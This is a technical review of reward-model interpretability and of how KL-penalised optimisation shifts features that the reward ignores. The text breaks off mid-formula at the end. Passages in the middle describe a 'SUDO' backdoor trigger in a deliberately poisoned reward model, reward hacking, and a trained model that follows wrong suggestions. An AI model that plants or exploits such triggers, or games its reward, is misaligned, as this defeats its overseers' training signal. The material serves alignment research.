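A reward model starts from a network that already represents much about text. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) evaluates reward models' representations with probes for six dimensions of preference, and Luo and colleagues argue that a single scalar reward may not capture the complexity of human preferences. The image classifiers show that a head's output need not depend on all the information in its input. But a randomly initialised reward head on a pretrained network will usually respond at least slightly to most directions at a middle layer, and training is unlikely to reduce a weak response to exactly zero. The exact number of directions the reward depends on is therefore probably large, even if a few of them account for most of the variance.

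The variety of the training data probably affects how quickly the contributions decline. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits linear preference models to 50 automatically discovered features of text. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, the largest positive weights were on educational content (0.283) and clearly separated sections (0.206). In SHP, which comes from Reddit, they were on surprise (0.217) and longer, more detailed answers (0.170). No single feature dominates in either model. Each model is still a single direction in the space of the 50 features, but computing those features from an earlier layer may require many more directions.

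*When Distance Distracts* also shows how much the training data matter. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the same small Gemma model reached 40% accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat pairs after training on one dataset and 73% after training on the other. An accuracy below 50% suggests that the first model relied on cues that favored the wrong response in those pairs, and training on the second dataset evidently reduced that reliance.

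People also apply different criteria to different prompts. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) sorts preferences into five domains: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each domain has five sub-features, and a language model infers which one in each domain probably led to an annotator's choice. The method assumes that a few features mostly decide any one comparison, but there are 25 features in total.

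Suppose that accuracy a matters for mathematics prompts and safety s for all others. If m is 1 for mathematics and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = m·a + (1 − m)·s.

As with ArmoRM, the score depends on a single direction for any one prompt. Across all prompts it depends on three, because the model also uses m to select the criterion. Such mixed data also limit gradient starvation, because a feature that separates every pair of safety responses does not reduce the loss on mathematics. A reward model could therefore have a low effective dimension on each kind of prompt and a much higher one on the whole dataset.

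## What probes, interventions and sparse features show

There are theoretical reasons to expect both few directions and many, so only measurements on trained reward models can settle the question. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, can show that a hidden state contains some piece of information, but not that the score depends on it. With the earlier toy score r = 2a + l, a probe might predict candour perfectly from the hidden state even though candour has no effect on the reward. A correlation between a feature and the score isn't enough either, because something else may cause both. To show that the score depends on a feature, one has to change the feature, rerun the rest of the network and see whether the score changes.

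### Probes for six dimensions of preference

*Probing Preference Representations* introduces MRMBench, a benchmark with six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, a linear classifier learns to predict a response's label from the frozen reward model's final hidden state. The training sets contain about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and the test sets about 1,000. In the easier version, each task has two labels, such as harmful and harmless. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a strong reward model, averaged 79.6% across the six tasks, against 75.2% for the baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No reward model ranked high on all six tasks.

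Probes on five reward models of different sizes and families all score exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because 90.9% of the test responses have the same label and the probes always predict it. If so, the score is no evidence that the hidden states represent complexity. The harmlessness results are more informative because they vary, from 54.5% for two of the models to 90.9% for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B. They show that at least some reward models carry information about harm that a linear classifier can read.

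Probe accuracy also correlates with how well a reward model works for training a language model. The researchers trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and then used each one to train a copy of the same language model. On every dimension, the correlation between probe accuracy and the language model's win rate was above 0.8. But more preference data could improve both probe accuracy and win rate without one causing the other.

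The paper also tries to identify which dimensions a reward model relies on for a given response. It groups labelled examples into clusters for each dimension and measures how far a new response's hidden state is from the centre of each cluster. A response to "How to make a pipe bomb?" lay close to the harmlessness centres, which the paper interprets as reliance on harmlessness. Some responses lay far from the centres of all six dimensions, and the paper suggests that their rewards depend on something else.

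However, distance to a centre is a poor measure of what the reward model relies on. With a linear head, the score depends only on the hidden state's component along the weight vector w, while the distance counts all 4,096 dimensions. A response could be far from every centre only in directions that the head ignores. It could also be close to a harmlessness centre because of its topic, even if the head gives harm no weight. The scores of responses that fit none of the six dimensions may depend on other preferences, or those responses may just be unusual texts.

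The distances are still useful in training. When the researchers discarded responses more than 140 units from every centre, the trained policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random. These results, from one training seed, suggest that scores are less reliable far from familiar examples, which would be true under either explanation.

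### Measurements on Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf examined two trained reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, on about 695 preference pairs each. The late separation along w noted earlier for Skywork appeared in every type of pair. For each type, the gap between the two responses reached half its final size, on average, 90% to 93% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, the gap reached half its final size earlier, at averages ranging from 64% of the way through for correctness pairs to 78% for safety pairs, though individual pairs varied much more than these averages.

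Nadaf suggests that Skywork assembles a single preference signal near the output, while ArmoRM's separate ratings form at different depths. However, the ArmoRM figures are approximate because they use the mean of its 19 rating directions. In both models, the measurement also shows only where the gap appears along one direction, not what produced it.

To measure a layer's causal effect by patching, Nadaf replaced the layer's output for the preferred response with its output for the dispreferred one and reran the network. The measured effects did not match the layers' apparent contributions, which come from projecting each output onto w. But each model's mean rank correlation between the two measures covers only three preference pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety.

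On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three feedforward layers had the largest apparent contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but almost no causal effect. The first feedforward layer had the largest causal effect, at 30.31 points. According to Nadaf, this mismatch arises because parallel paths compensate when a late layer's output changes, but nothing can compensate for a damaged early layer.

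Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feedforward layer, because only the final normalisation and the head come after it. A more likely cause is that the library copies activations only up to the length of the shorter response, while the head reads only the last token. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the swap leaves the last token unchanged, so a swap at the last layer cannot change the score.

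The effect of swapping the first layer's activations also looks suspiciously large, at almost five times the average gap of 6.4 points between helpfulness pairs. The swap combines one response's words with activations computed from another's, so the network may have been reacting to an input unlike anything it normally receives. These experiments therefore support Nadaf's advice to test causal claims by intervention, but they provide little evidence about which layers matter in normal use.

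Nadaf also estimated directions for six concepts, by averaging the differences between the hidden states of contrasting examples, and measured the cosine of each with w. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in either direction. To test for a causal effect, Nadaf then added varying amounts of each concept direction to the hidden state and recorded how much the score rose per unit. The last column divides this slope by the cosine:

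| Concept (Skywork) | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The score rose in almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But the nearly constant ratio suggests a simpler explanation. If one adds α units of a concept direction v, of length 1, at the final layer, a linear head gives

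r(h + αv) = r(h) + α · ‖w‖ · cos(w, v).

The response is a straight line for any v, including a random one, and its slope is the cosine times ‖w‖. The final normalisation changes the constant, but the line stays nearly straight when α is small compared with the length of h. Nadaf doesn't state which layer the experiment used, but the library's default is the final one. If the experiment used that default, the slopes contain almost no information beyond the cosines. Adding the same directions at a middle layer would be a real test, because the later layers could then amplify their effect, make it nonlinear or cancel it.

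On ArmoRM, the cosines are much smaller, between −0.052 and 0.080, and the ratio of slope to cosine varies by about a factor of two. One would expect this if the cosines use the average of ArmoRM's directions while its scores use a different combination for each prompt. The small cosines therefore don't show that ArmoRM's scores are unaffected by these concepts.

The concept labels also need checking. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions raise Skywork's score. In a separate test, Nadaf scored pairs of responses written to differ in one attribute. Skywork gave lower scores to the longer, more confident and more sycophantic versions, although the directions for verbosity, confidence and agreement all raise the score. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery, which would explain the conflict over agreement. The conflicts could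 be due to chance, since there were only two or three pairs per attribute, or the concept directions could share something else, such as the general quality of the examples.

### Sparse features for safety

Choosing concepts in advance risks missing whatever the reward model actually responds to. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states using a large learned dictionary, avoids this by finding its own features. It approximates the hidden state as

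h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c,

where each d is a direction, each f measures how active that feature is, and c is a constant. For any one input, nearly all the activations f are zero. This does not make the representation low-dimensional. Each response may activate only 64 features, but different responses activate different ones, and together the features can involve every direction of the hidden state.

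In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the hidden states three quarters of the way through each network. To find safety features, they picked the features whose activations differed most between chosen and rejected responses, asked GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety, and kept 32 with the highest rating.

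To test the 32 features, Shi and colleagues used them to score how strongly each preference pair favoured safe behaviour, then reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, reduced the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 92.3% to 83.1%, while reversing the same number at random gave 93.2%. Reversing 5% reduced safety accuracy to 71.8% but did not reduce accuracy on ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy by about two points.

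The features clearly identify pairs with a large influence on safety training. But the experiment never changed the original reward models' activations, so it doesn't show whether those models use the features to compute their scores. A classifier that recognised refusals might have selected many of the same pairs.

The top-ranked feature has a misleading label. GPT-4o labelled it as representing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but it is more active in the chosen responses, which are usually safer. In one of the paper's examples, about classism, its strong activation favours the chosen response. The feature may respond to the topic of discrimination, even in responses that condemn discrimination.

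### Features that change when the wording does

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) provides more direct causal evidence. The researchers changed preference pairs without changing which response was better, and kept the cases where the change reversed a reward model's originally correct ranking. Some changes were paraphrases. Others added a warning to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. A third kind inserted the word "SUDO" into the prompt, a trigger that reversed the rankings of a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data. The paper calls features unstable if they respond strongly to such changes. (The word can also mean that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is a separate problem.)

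A small classifier detected the altered pairs much better from sparse features than from raw hidden states. For paraphrased safety pairs on a Skywork model, its accuracy was 94.6% with sparse features and 50.9%, about chance, with raw states. The raw states also contain the information, since the autoencoder computes its features from them. But the comparison averages each representation over all the tokens in a response, and averaging raw states can hide a large change at a few tokens. The autoencoder processes each token before the averaging, so a feature that is active at only a few tokens still shows up.

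To test whether the reward model uses the unstable features, the researchers suppressed those that were most overactive on altered inputs and reran the rest of the network. On altered safety pairs, where every ranking was wrong before the intervention, the results depended on the type of change:

| Change to the pair | Rankings corrected |
|---|---|
| Trigger word in the poisoned model | 95.1% |
| Added warnings and reassurances | 25.2% to 60.5% |
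| Paraphrases | 25.5% to 44.0% |

The ranges cover four reward models. The backdoor appears to work through a fairly small set of features, while paraphrasing seems to affect the score in more varied ways. The number of directions involved in a failure may therefore depend on the kind of failure.

Part of the effect could come from replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's approximation of it, which the intervention does before suppressing any features. The approximation loses whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. On one Skywork model, the intervention lowered accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to about 60%. Running the network on the approximation without suppressing any features would separate the effect of the replacement from that of the suppression.

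The paper's other method corrected more rankings in most cases, but it is weaker evidence about how the reward model works because it leaves the original network unchanged and adds a learned correction to the final score. Its success shows that sparse features contain enough information to fix many errors, but doesn't show that those features caused the errors.

### When sparse features measure form instead of quality

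Sparse features can separate good responses from bad ones without representing what makes a response good. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) give an example from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations these solutions produced in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model.

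With all 16,384 features, the two groups of solutions hardly separated. Their silhouette score was 0.005, on a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfectly distinct ones. The score rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the features that distinguished the groups and plotted them with a method that emphasises clusters. Much of this increase came from the selection itself, because the researchers measured separation on the same solutions they had used to choose the features.

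The features also largely reflected whether a solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward solutions and 453 for low-reward ones. A classifier that used only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed answer ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. A classifier that used counts of individual words did better. When Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with an autoencoder trained on general text, the high- and low-reward solutions did not separate, even after they selected the features that differed most.

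This study did not examine a preference reward model, but SAFER selects features similarly, by comparing chosen and rejected responses. SAFER's RewardBench results come from pairs not used to select the features, which rules out the first problem but not the second. Safe responses tend to contain apologies, refusals and offers of alternatives, and features that detect these phrases might identify safety-related pairs just as well as features that represent harm.

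### Why a few features can be enough to predict preferences

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *SparseRM* that a reward model can predict some preferences accurately from only 256 directions. They used the hidden states of a frozen language model, Gemma-2-9B, and a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on it. From the autoencoder's features, they selected 128 that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They then measured how far each hidden state lay along these features' directions and trained a small network to turn the 256 numbers into a score.

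They compared this with other inputs to the same kind of network, after training on about 1,000 preference pairs:

| Input | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The selected directions predicted preferences almost as well as the full hidden state, but random directions came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of them. A few hundred random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, so responses that are easy to tell apart in the full hidden state are usually still easy to tell apart after projection. Random heads were also a strong baseline for Decomposed Reward Models. The good results with 256 directions therefore suggest that the relevant information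 is spread widely and easy to recover, rather than concentrated in those directions.

Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalise better to new text than the full hidden state. When they used each reward model to filter a language model's own responses for further training, the selected directions led to results 0.3 to 1.2 points better. The safety comparisons used 1,000 test examples each, so a gap of about one point is within ordinary sampling error.

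Even if a few selected directions were clearly best, this would not show how many directions an ordinary reward model uses. SparseRM measures how well a new predictor can match people's choices, while the effective dimension measures how well a few directions reproduce an existing model's scores. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that people care only about accuracy, h₁, and always choose the more accurate response, but a reward model also responds to ten features that nobody cares about:

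r = h₁ + (h₂² + … + h₁₁²)/√20,

where all eleven inputs are independent standard normal variables. Accuracy alone predicts every choice, while the reward model predicts only about 75% of them. But accuracy accounts for just half of the variance in the score, and each of the other features accounts for 5%. One needs ten of the eleven directions to explain 95% of the variance. One direction is enough to predict what people prefer, and it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the reward model depends on only one.

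Conversely, a reward model may use a single direction that predicts preferences poorly while its hidden state contains many better ones. In a mild case of this, Eldagla and colleagues improved predictions by fitting a new direction to people's choices.

Named features can also help predict choices while describing little of the representation. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to prefer one option over another, condensed the reasons into a few named dimensions, and located each dimension in a text encoder's representation. For language-model responses, 15 dimensions covered 6% of the variance in the differences between options, which was 14% of the most that any 15 directions could cover. For moral dilemmas and films, ten dimensions covered roughly 14% to 17% of the total variance. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films,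 with about 450 people for each, preference models guided by the named dimensions predicted choices significantly better than models that used random projections.

The remaining variance may include many differences between options that hardly affect anyone's choice, as well as preferences that the language model did not name. Wojtowicz and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work by Movva and colleagues (2025), who label features found automatically in datasets that already contain human judgements. Such features could reveal preferences that nobody thought to list, but they would still describe people's choices and not necessarily what a reward model uses.

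### Reward models that must use sparse features

One way to be sure that a reward model uses sparse features is to build it so that it has no alternative. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, take a language model, remove its later layers, and attach a frozen sparse encoder at the cut. A linear head then computes the score as

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M,

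where z is the list of feature activations. They call the result SARM and train the remaining layers and the head on the Skywork preference data. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Llama-8B scored 71.8.

In Zhang and colleagues' reward model, the features affect the score directly. Changing the weight on one safety-related feature clearly raised scores for safe responses to safety questions but hardly changed scores for other responses. The learned dictionary also seems to help, since replacing the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size reduced the overall score from 73.6 to 68.4.

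SARM needs few active features per response. In a smaller model built from the first half of a three-billion-parameter network, allowing 48 active features gave an overall score of 62.0, and allowing 240 gave 62.9. But the encoder chooses these features from a dictionary of about 49,000, 16 times the width of the hidden state it takes as input. Different responses use different features, so the reward can still depend on every direction of that hidden state. Explaining the whole reward model may therefore take a very long list of features, even if a short list is enough to explain each reward.

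When Zhang and colleagues cut the same network after a quarter of its layers, the overall score was only 36.2. Cutting it at the midpoint raised the score to 62.5, close to the 62.9 it reached with all its layers. The first half of a network can therefore be enough for nearly the full score, although Nadaf found that Skywork's preference gap along w appears mostly in the last tenth of its layers. Late separation along w thus need not mean that preferences can only form late. Skywork itself may still lack the necessary information at its midpoint, since SARM trains the earlier layers to provide it.

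SARM computes its score from sparse features by design, so it can't show whether ordinary reward models depend on such features. An ordinary reward model could combine thousands of weak signals that do not correspond to any feature in the dictionary.

### Whether a few sparse features account for the score

As a more direct test, Nadaf proposes training a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of an ordinary reward model, ranking the autoencoder's features by their contribution to the score, and measuring how much of the variance in scores on new responses the top k features explain. If a small k explained most of the variance, the reward model would depend mainly on a few features. Nadaf had not run this test and lists it as the next priority. It need not take much compute, since training an autoencoder for one layer takes about 8 to 24 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

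SARM, SparseRM and SAFER do not show whether learned preference reward models depend on only a few input directions. The study of unstable features is more relevant because it intervenes on ordinary reward models, but it measures how many wrong rankings the intervention corrects, not how much of the overall variance in scores a few features explain.

The choice of layer would affect what the test measures. At the final layer, a linear head gives feature i a contribution of fᵢ(w·dᵢ), ignoring the final normalisation. These contributions add up to the score, apart from the autoencoder's error. The test would then show how many features make up the single direction w, not how many input directions the score depends on. The toy score r = 2a + l, for example, has two features but depends on one direction.

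At a middle layer, the projection w·dᵢ no longer reliably measures a feature's effect, because later layers transform the feature before it reaches the head. One would have to use the earlier donor test instead, keeping the top k sparse features rather than directions from the gradient outer product. The swap should also include the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, since the reward model may use it. Random sets of k features would be the baseline, and SparseRM's results suggest they could do surprisingly well.

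Even if a few features explained most of the variance, the remaining features could still matter. Suppose one feature adds one point to the score and is active in half of all responses, while another adds five points but is active in only 1%. Each contributes about 0.25 to the variance, so they would rank equally in the test, even though the second has five times the effect when it appears. If training a policy made the rare feature active in half of the policy's responses, its contribution would rise from about 0.25 to 6.25.

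## What training a policy does along directions the reward ignores

If a reward model's score depends on only a few directions, the hidden state can change along all the others without affecting the policy's reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that training therefore leaves behaviour along the ignored directions unconstrained, because an agent that receives a single score can optimise only along the score's gradient. Every direction perpendicular to the gradient is, in their word, "uncontrolled".

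When training includes a KL penalty, the policy that training aims for changes a feature the reward ignores only to the extent that the feature varies with the reward among the reference policy's responses. But a feature can vary with the reward for many reasons, and training may end far from the policy it aims for.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. With π_ref again standing for the reference policy, define a new policy

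π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result into the KL-penalised objective gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. This proof appears in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). In *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Dymetman derives the formula from a more general result and notes that researchers in several fields found it independently. The formula requires the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy to be finite, which always holds if the score has an upper limit.

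Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their scores are 1, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5, an extra point multiplies a response's relative probability by e², or about 7.4. The optimal policy therefore gives the three responses probabilities of about 37%, 18% and 45%. The first response is still exactly twice as likely as the second.

### Responses with equal scores keep their proportions

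The same thing happens with any two responses, because

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the scores are equal, the last factor is 1. The optimal policy therefore has the same distribution as the reference policy among responses that share a score. If 70% of the reference policy's responses at every score use American spelling, 70% of the optimal policy's responses will too.

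The KL penalty is what keeps these proportions fixed. One can split the divergence into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the two distributions of scores + average KL between the two distributions of responses at each score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this decomposition in one of its proofs. Changing the mix of responses at a given score increases the penalty through the second part but doesn't increase the reward, so that part is zero for the optimal policy.

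Ignored features can still change, because training changes how often each score occurs. Suppose that 40% of the reference policy's responses with a score of 5 admit uncertainty, but only 10% of those with a score of 8 do. As the policy moves towards scores of 8, admissions of uncertainty become rarer, even if the reward model gives them no weight. For any feature a, the change in its average is

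E_π*[a] − E_ref[a] = Cov_ref(a, e^(r/β)/Z).

Best-of-n sampling also preserves the proportions among responses with equal scores, because it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. For continuous scores, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that the factor for a response with score r is n · F(r)^(n−1), where F(r) is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than r. With n = 4, a response at the median becomes half as likely and one at the top becomes four times as likely.

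The two methods also give similar results in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared them on pools of 8,192 responses per prompt and found that the "gold" reward, which stands in for true quality, followed the same growth law under both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a variant that draws n at random achieves a nearly optimal trade-off between score and KL divergence.

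### A Gaussian example

If the hidden states h of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, and the score is linear, r = w·h, one can calculate the change exactly. Multiplying a normal density by e^(w·h/β) gives another normal density with the same covariance and a mean shifted by

Σw / β.

Along any direction v, the mean moves by Cov(v·h, r)/β, which can be nonzero even when v is at right angles to w.

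Suppose two features, q and a, each have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.5. The score equals q and ignores a. With β = 0.5, training raises q by 2 and lowers a by 1. The true value rises by 1 if it is q + a, but falls by 1 if people care three times as much about a as about q, so that it is q + 3a. If the features were uncorrelated, training would not change a.

More generally, if the true value is q + ka and the correlation is ρ, training changes the true value by (1 + kρ)/β. The sign of the change doesn't depend on the KL coefficient β, so in this example a stronger penalty would reduce the harm from a bad reward model but not reverse it.

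Best-of-n gives nearly the same result. The highest of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2, so choosing the response with the highest q from 27 samples raises q by about 2 and lowers a by about 1. The KL divergence is about 2.3, compared with exactly 2 for the optimal policy.

Many small correlations can do more harm than one large one. Suppose the score ignores 25 features that are uncorrelated with one another, and each has a correlation of only −0.1 with q. With β = 0.5, q rises by 2 and each feature falls by 0.2, which would be hard to notice in any one of them. If each feature matters as much as q, their combined fall of 5 outweighs the gain in q.

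Outside the Gaussian case, training can change a feature even if it is uncorrelated with the reward. Let q be normal as before, but let a = 1 − q², which is highest when q is average and lower at both extremes. The correlation between q and a is still zero. If training raises the mean of q by m, the mean of a falls by m², so the mean of the true value q + a changes by m − m². This mean rises until m = 0.5, returns to its starting point at m = 1, and is 2 below it at m = 2. Unlike in the Gaussian case, a stronger penalty can therefore turn a loss into a gain by keeping m below 1.

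### Evidence from training runs

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply the same reasoning to single training steps. Let ω(y) be the factor by which a step multiplies the probability of response y. For any fixed trait of the responses, the step changes the trait's average by exactly the covariance between the trait and ω. Biologists call this the Price equation and use it to explain how selection for one trait changes others. The equation holds for every update, with or without a KL penalty.

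In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts included a suggested answer from another person, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the training suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs in each condition produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 50% of the time, one of the three runs did. No run did when the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no suggestions. The example prompt has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, and following it has no systematic connection with the reward.

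The reward did not quite ignore following suggestions in this experiment, because following them was a way to get the right answer. A second experiment used features with no such obvious role. Soubki and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems with a small KL penalty and tracked 15 sparse features halfway through the network. Features that initially correlated positively with the reward generally rose, those that correlated negatively generally fell, and five with almost no correlation stayed close to where they started, apart from some temporary changes. The theory predicts this, but five features are a small sample, and the reward came from an answer checker, not a learned preference model.

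Soubki and colleagues' estimates from the Price equation also matched the measured changes, with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. The equation is an identity that uses the model's probabilities after each step to account for a change that has already happened, which makes the match less impressive. They acknowledge that the equation can't forecast a training run.

### When features compete for a budget

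A negative correlation between rewarded and ignored features may arise because both draw on the same limited resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an extreme case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value every attribute of the world, but an agent optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. They prove (Theorem 1) that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

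The theorem makes four main assumptions. The proxy is continuous and always increases with each attribute it includes. All attributes, included or not, use up a shared budget. Each attribute has a lower limit. The agent eventually reaches the highest proxy value the budget allows. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum at that point, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase an included attribute, which would raise the proxy further. Every omitted attribute must therefore end up at its minimum.

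Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". For example, if the budget is q + a ≤ 10 and people value 2q + a, the best choice is to spend everything on q. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome is certain to be bad. Roughly, if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, optimisation takes people's utility below any chosen level, provided the lower limit of some unmentioned attribute is low enough.

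The model has no reference policy and no KL penalty, so the theorem does not contradict the result about equal scores. One can combine the two. Suppose the reference policy's responses are spread evenly over all combinations of q and a that are at least zero and satisfy q + a ≤ 10. Both features then average 3.3, and their correlation is −0.5, as in the Gaussian example. If the score is q, the optimal policy gives these averages:

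| β | Average q | Average a | q + a | q + 3a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 0.05 | 9.95 | 10.05 |

Among responses with a score of 9, a is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it is under the reference policy. But a can be large only in low-scoring responses, which the optimal policy rarely produces. As β approaches zero, a approaches its minimum, as the theorem implies.

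How much this matters for language models depends on whether increasing one feature requires reducing another. A response of limited length has less room for caveats if it contains more detail, and a refusal trades helpfulness for safety. But a response can often become more candid without becoming less accurate, and in those cases the assumption of a shared budget fails.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the agent must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value and the proxy scores the mentioned attributes correctly. A KL penalty is weaker than this because it preserves the distribution of ignored features among outputs with the same score, but not their overall average.

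### Effort that the evaluation does not cover

Wang and Huang's equilibrium model also has a budget, but the agent retains some concern for what the evaluation leaves out. A task has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns in each. If wᵢ is the true importance of dimension i and sᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the importance were

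λsᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for covered dimensions, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for the others.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a dimension the evaluation doesn't cover, and usually puts in less.

For example, suppose two dimensions are equally important, but the evaluation covers only the first, which it weights correctly. Quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The ideal split is 50–50, which gives a total quality of 14.1. With λ = 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80–20 and total quality falls to 13.4. With λ = 0.9, the split is 99–1 and total quality is 10.9.

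In the model, the agent underinvests in uncovered dimensions but still puts some effort into them as long as λ is below 1, so the model does not show that ignored directions are uncontrolled. The 1 − λ term acts somewhat like a KL penalty, but it pulls the agent towards what people value, whereas the penalty pulls a policy towards the reference policy, which may have been neither accurate nor candid.

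The claim also rests on the mistaken assumption that a scalar reward can constrain only one dimension. The score −(q₁ − 5)² − (q₂ − 5)² − … − (q_N − 5)² is a single number with a single gradient direction at each point, but that direction changes from point to point, and the score reaches its maximum only when all N features equal 5. A scalar reward leaves a feature uncontrolled only if the score doesn't depend on that feature anywhere the policy goes.

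Wang and Huang propose a distortion index to predict which dimensions an agent will neglect. The index is the importance the agent acts on divided by the true importance. They state that a covered dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but the example above shows that this cutoff is wrong. If the evaluation gives the first dimension a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 and λ is 0.5, its index is 0.95, yet it gets 78% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. Whether a dimension gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Nadaf's library includes a version of the index that rates each dimension's coverage relative to the best-covered one.

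### A weak or absent penalty

The equal-score result applies only to exactly equal scores, and when β is small, even a slight difference in score can change the policy substantially. If two responses score 5.00 and 4.99, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 raises the first one's probability relative to the second by 2%. At β = 0.001 it raises it by a factor of about 22,000. Since few directions are likely to have a weight of exactly zero, a very small β can make the policy sensitive to directions whose weights are negligible for most purposes. This matters most once the main feature has reached the highest value that real responses allow, because the policy can then increase the reward only along the directions with tiny weights.

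Two analyses use forward KL, a penalty that swaps the roles of the trained and reference policies, and reach similar conclusions. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers a policy that chooses between several strategies for solving a problem. If the best strategy earns at least one point more reward than any other and starts with a probability of 20%, the others keep a combined probability of at most 0.8% at β = 0.01. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, when the reward is noisy, any positive β prevents the policy from collapsing completely into bad responses, but the policy can come arbitrarily close to complete collapse as β approaches zero.

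With no penalty at all, the objective doesn't favour any particular mix of equally good responses, so the mix depends on the training algorithm. Ordinary gradient ascent favours responses that are already common. Consider a policy with one adjustable parameter, or logit, for each response. The gradient for a logit is

π(y) · (r(y) − average score),

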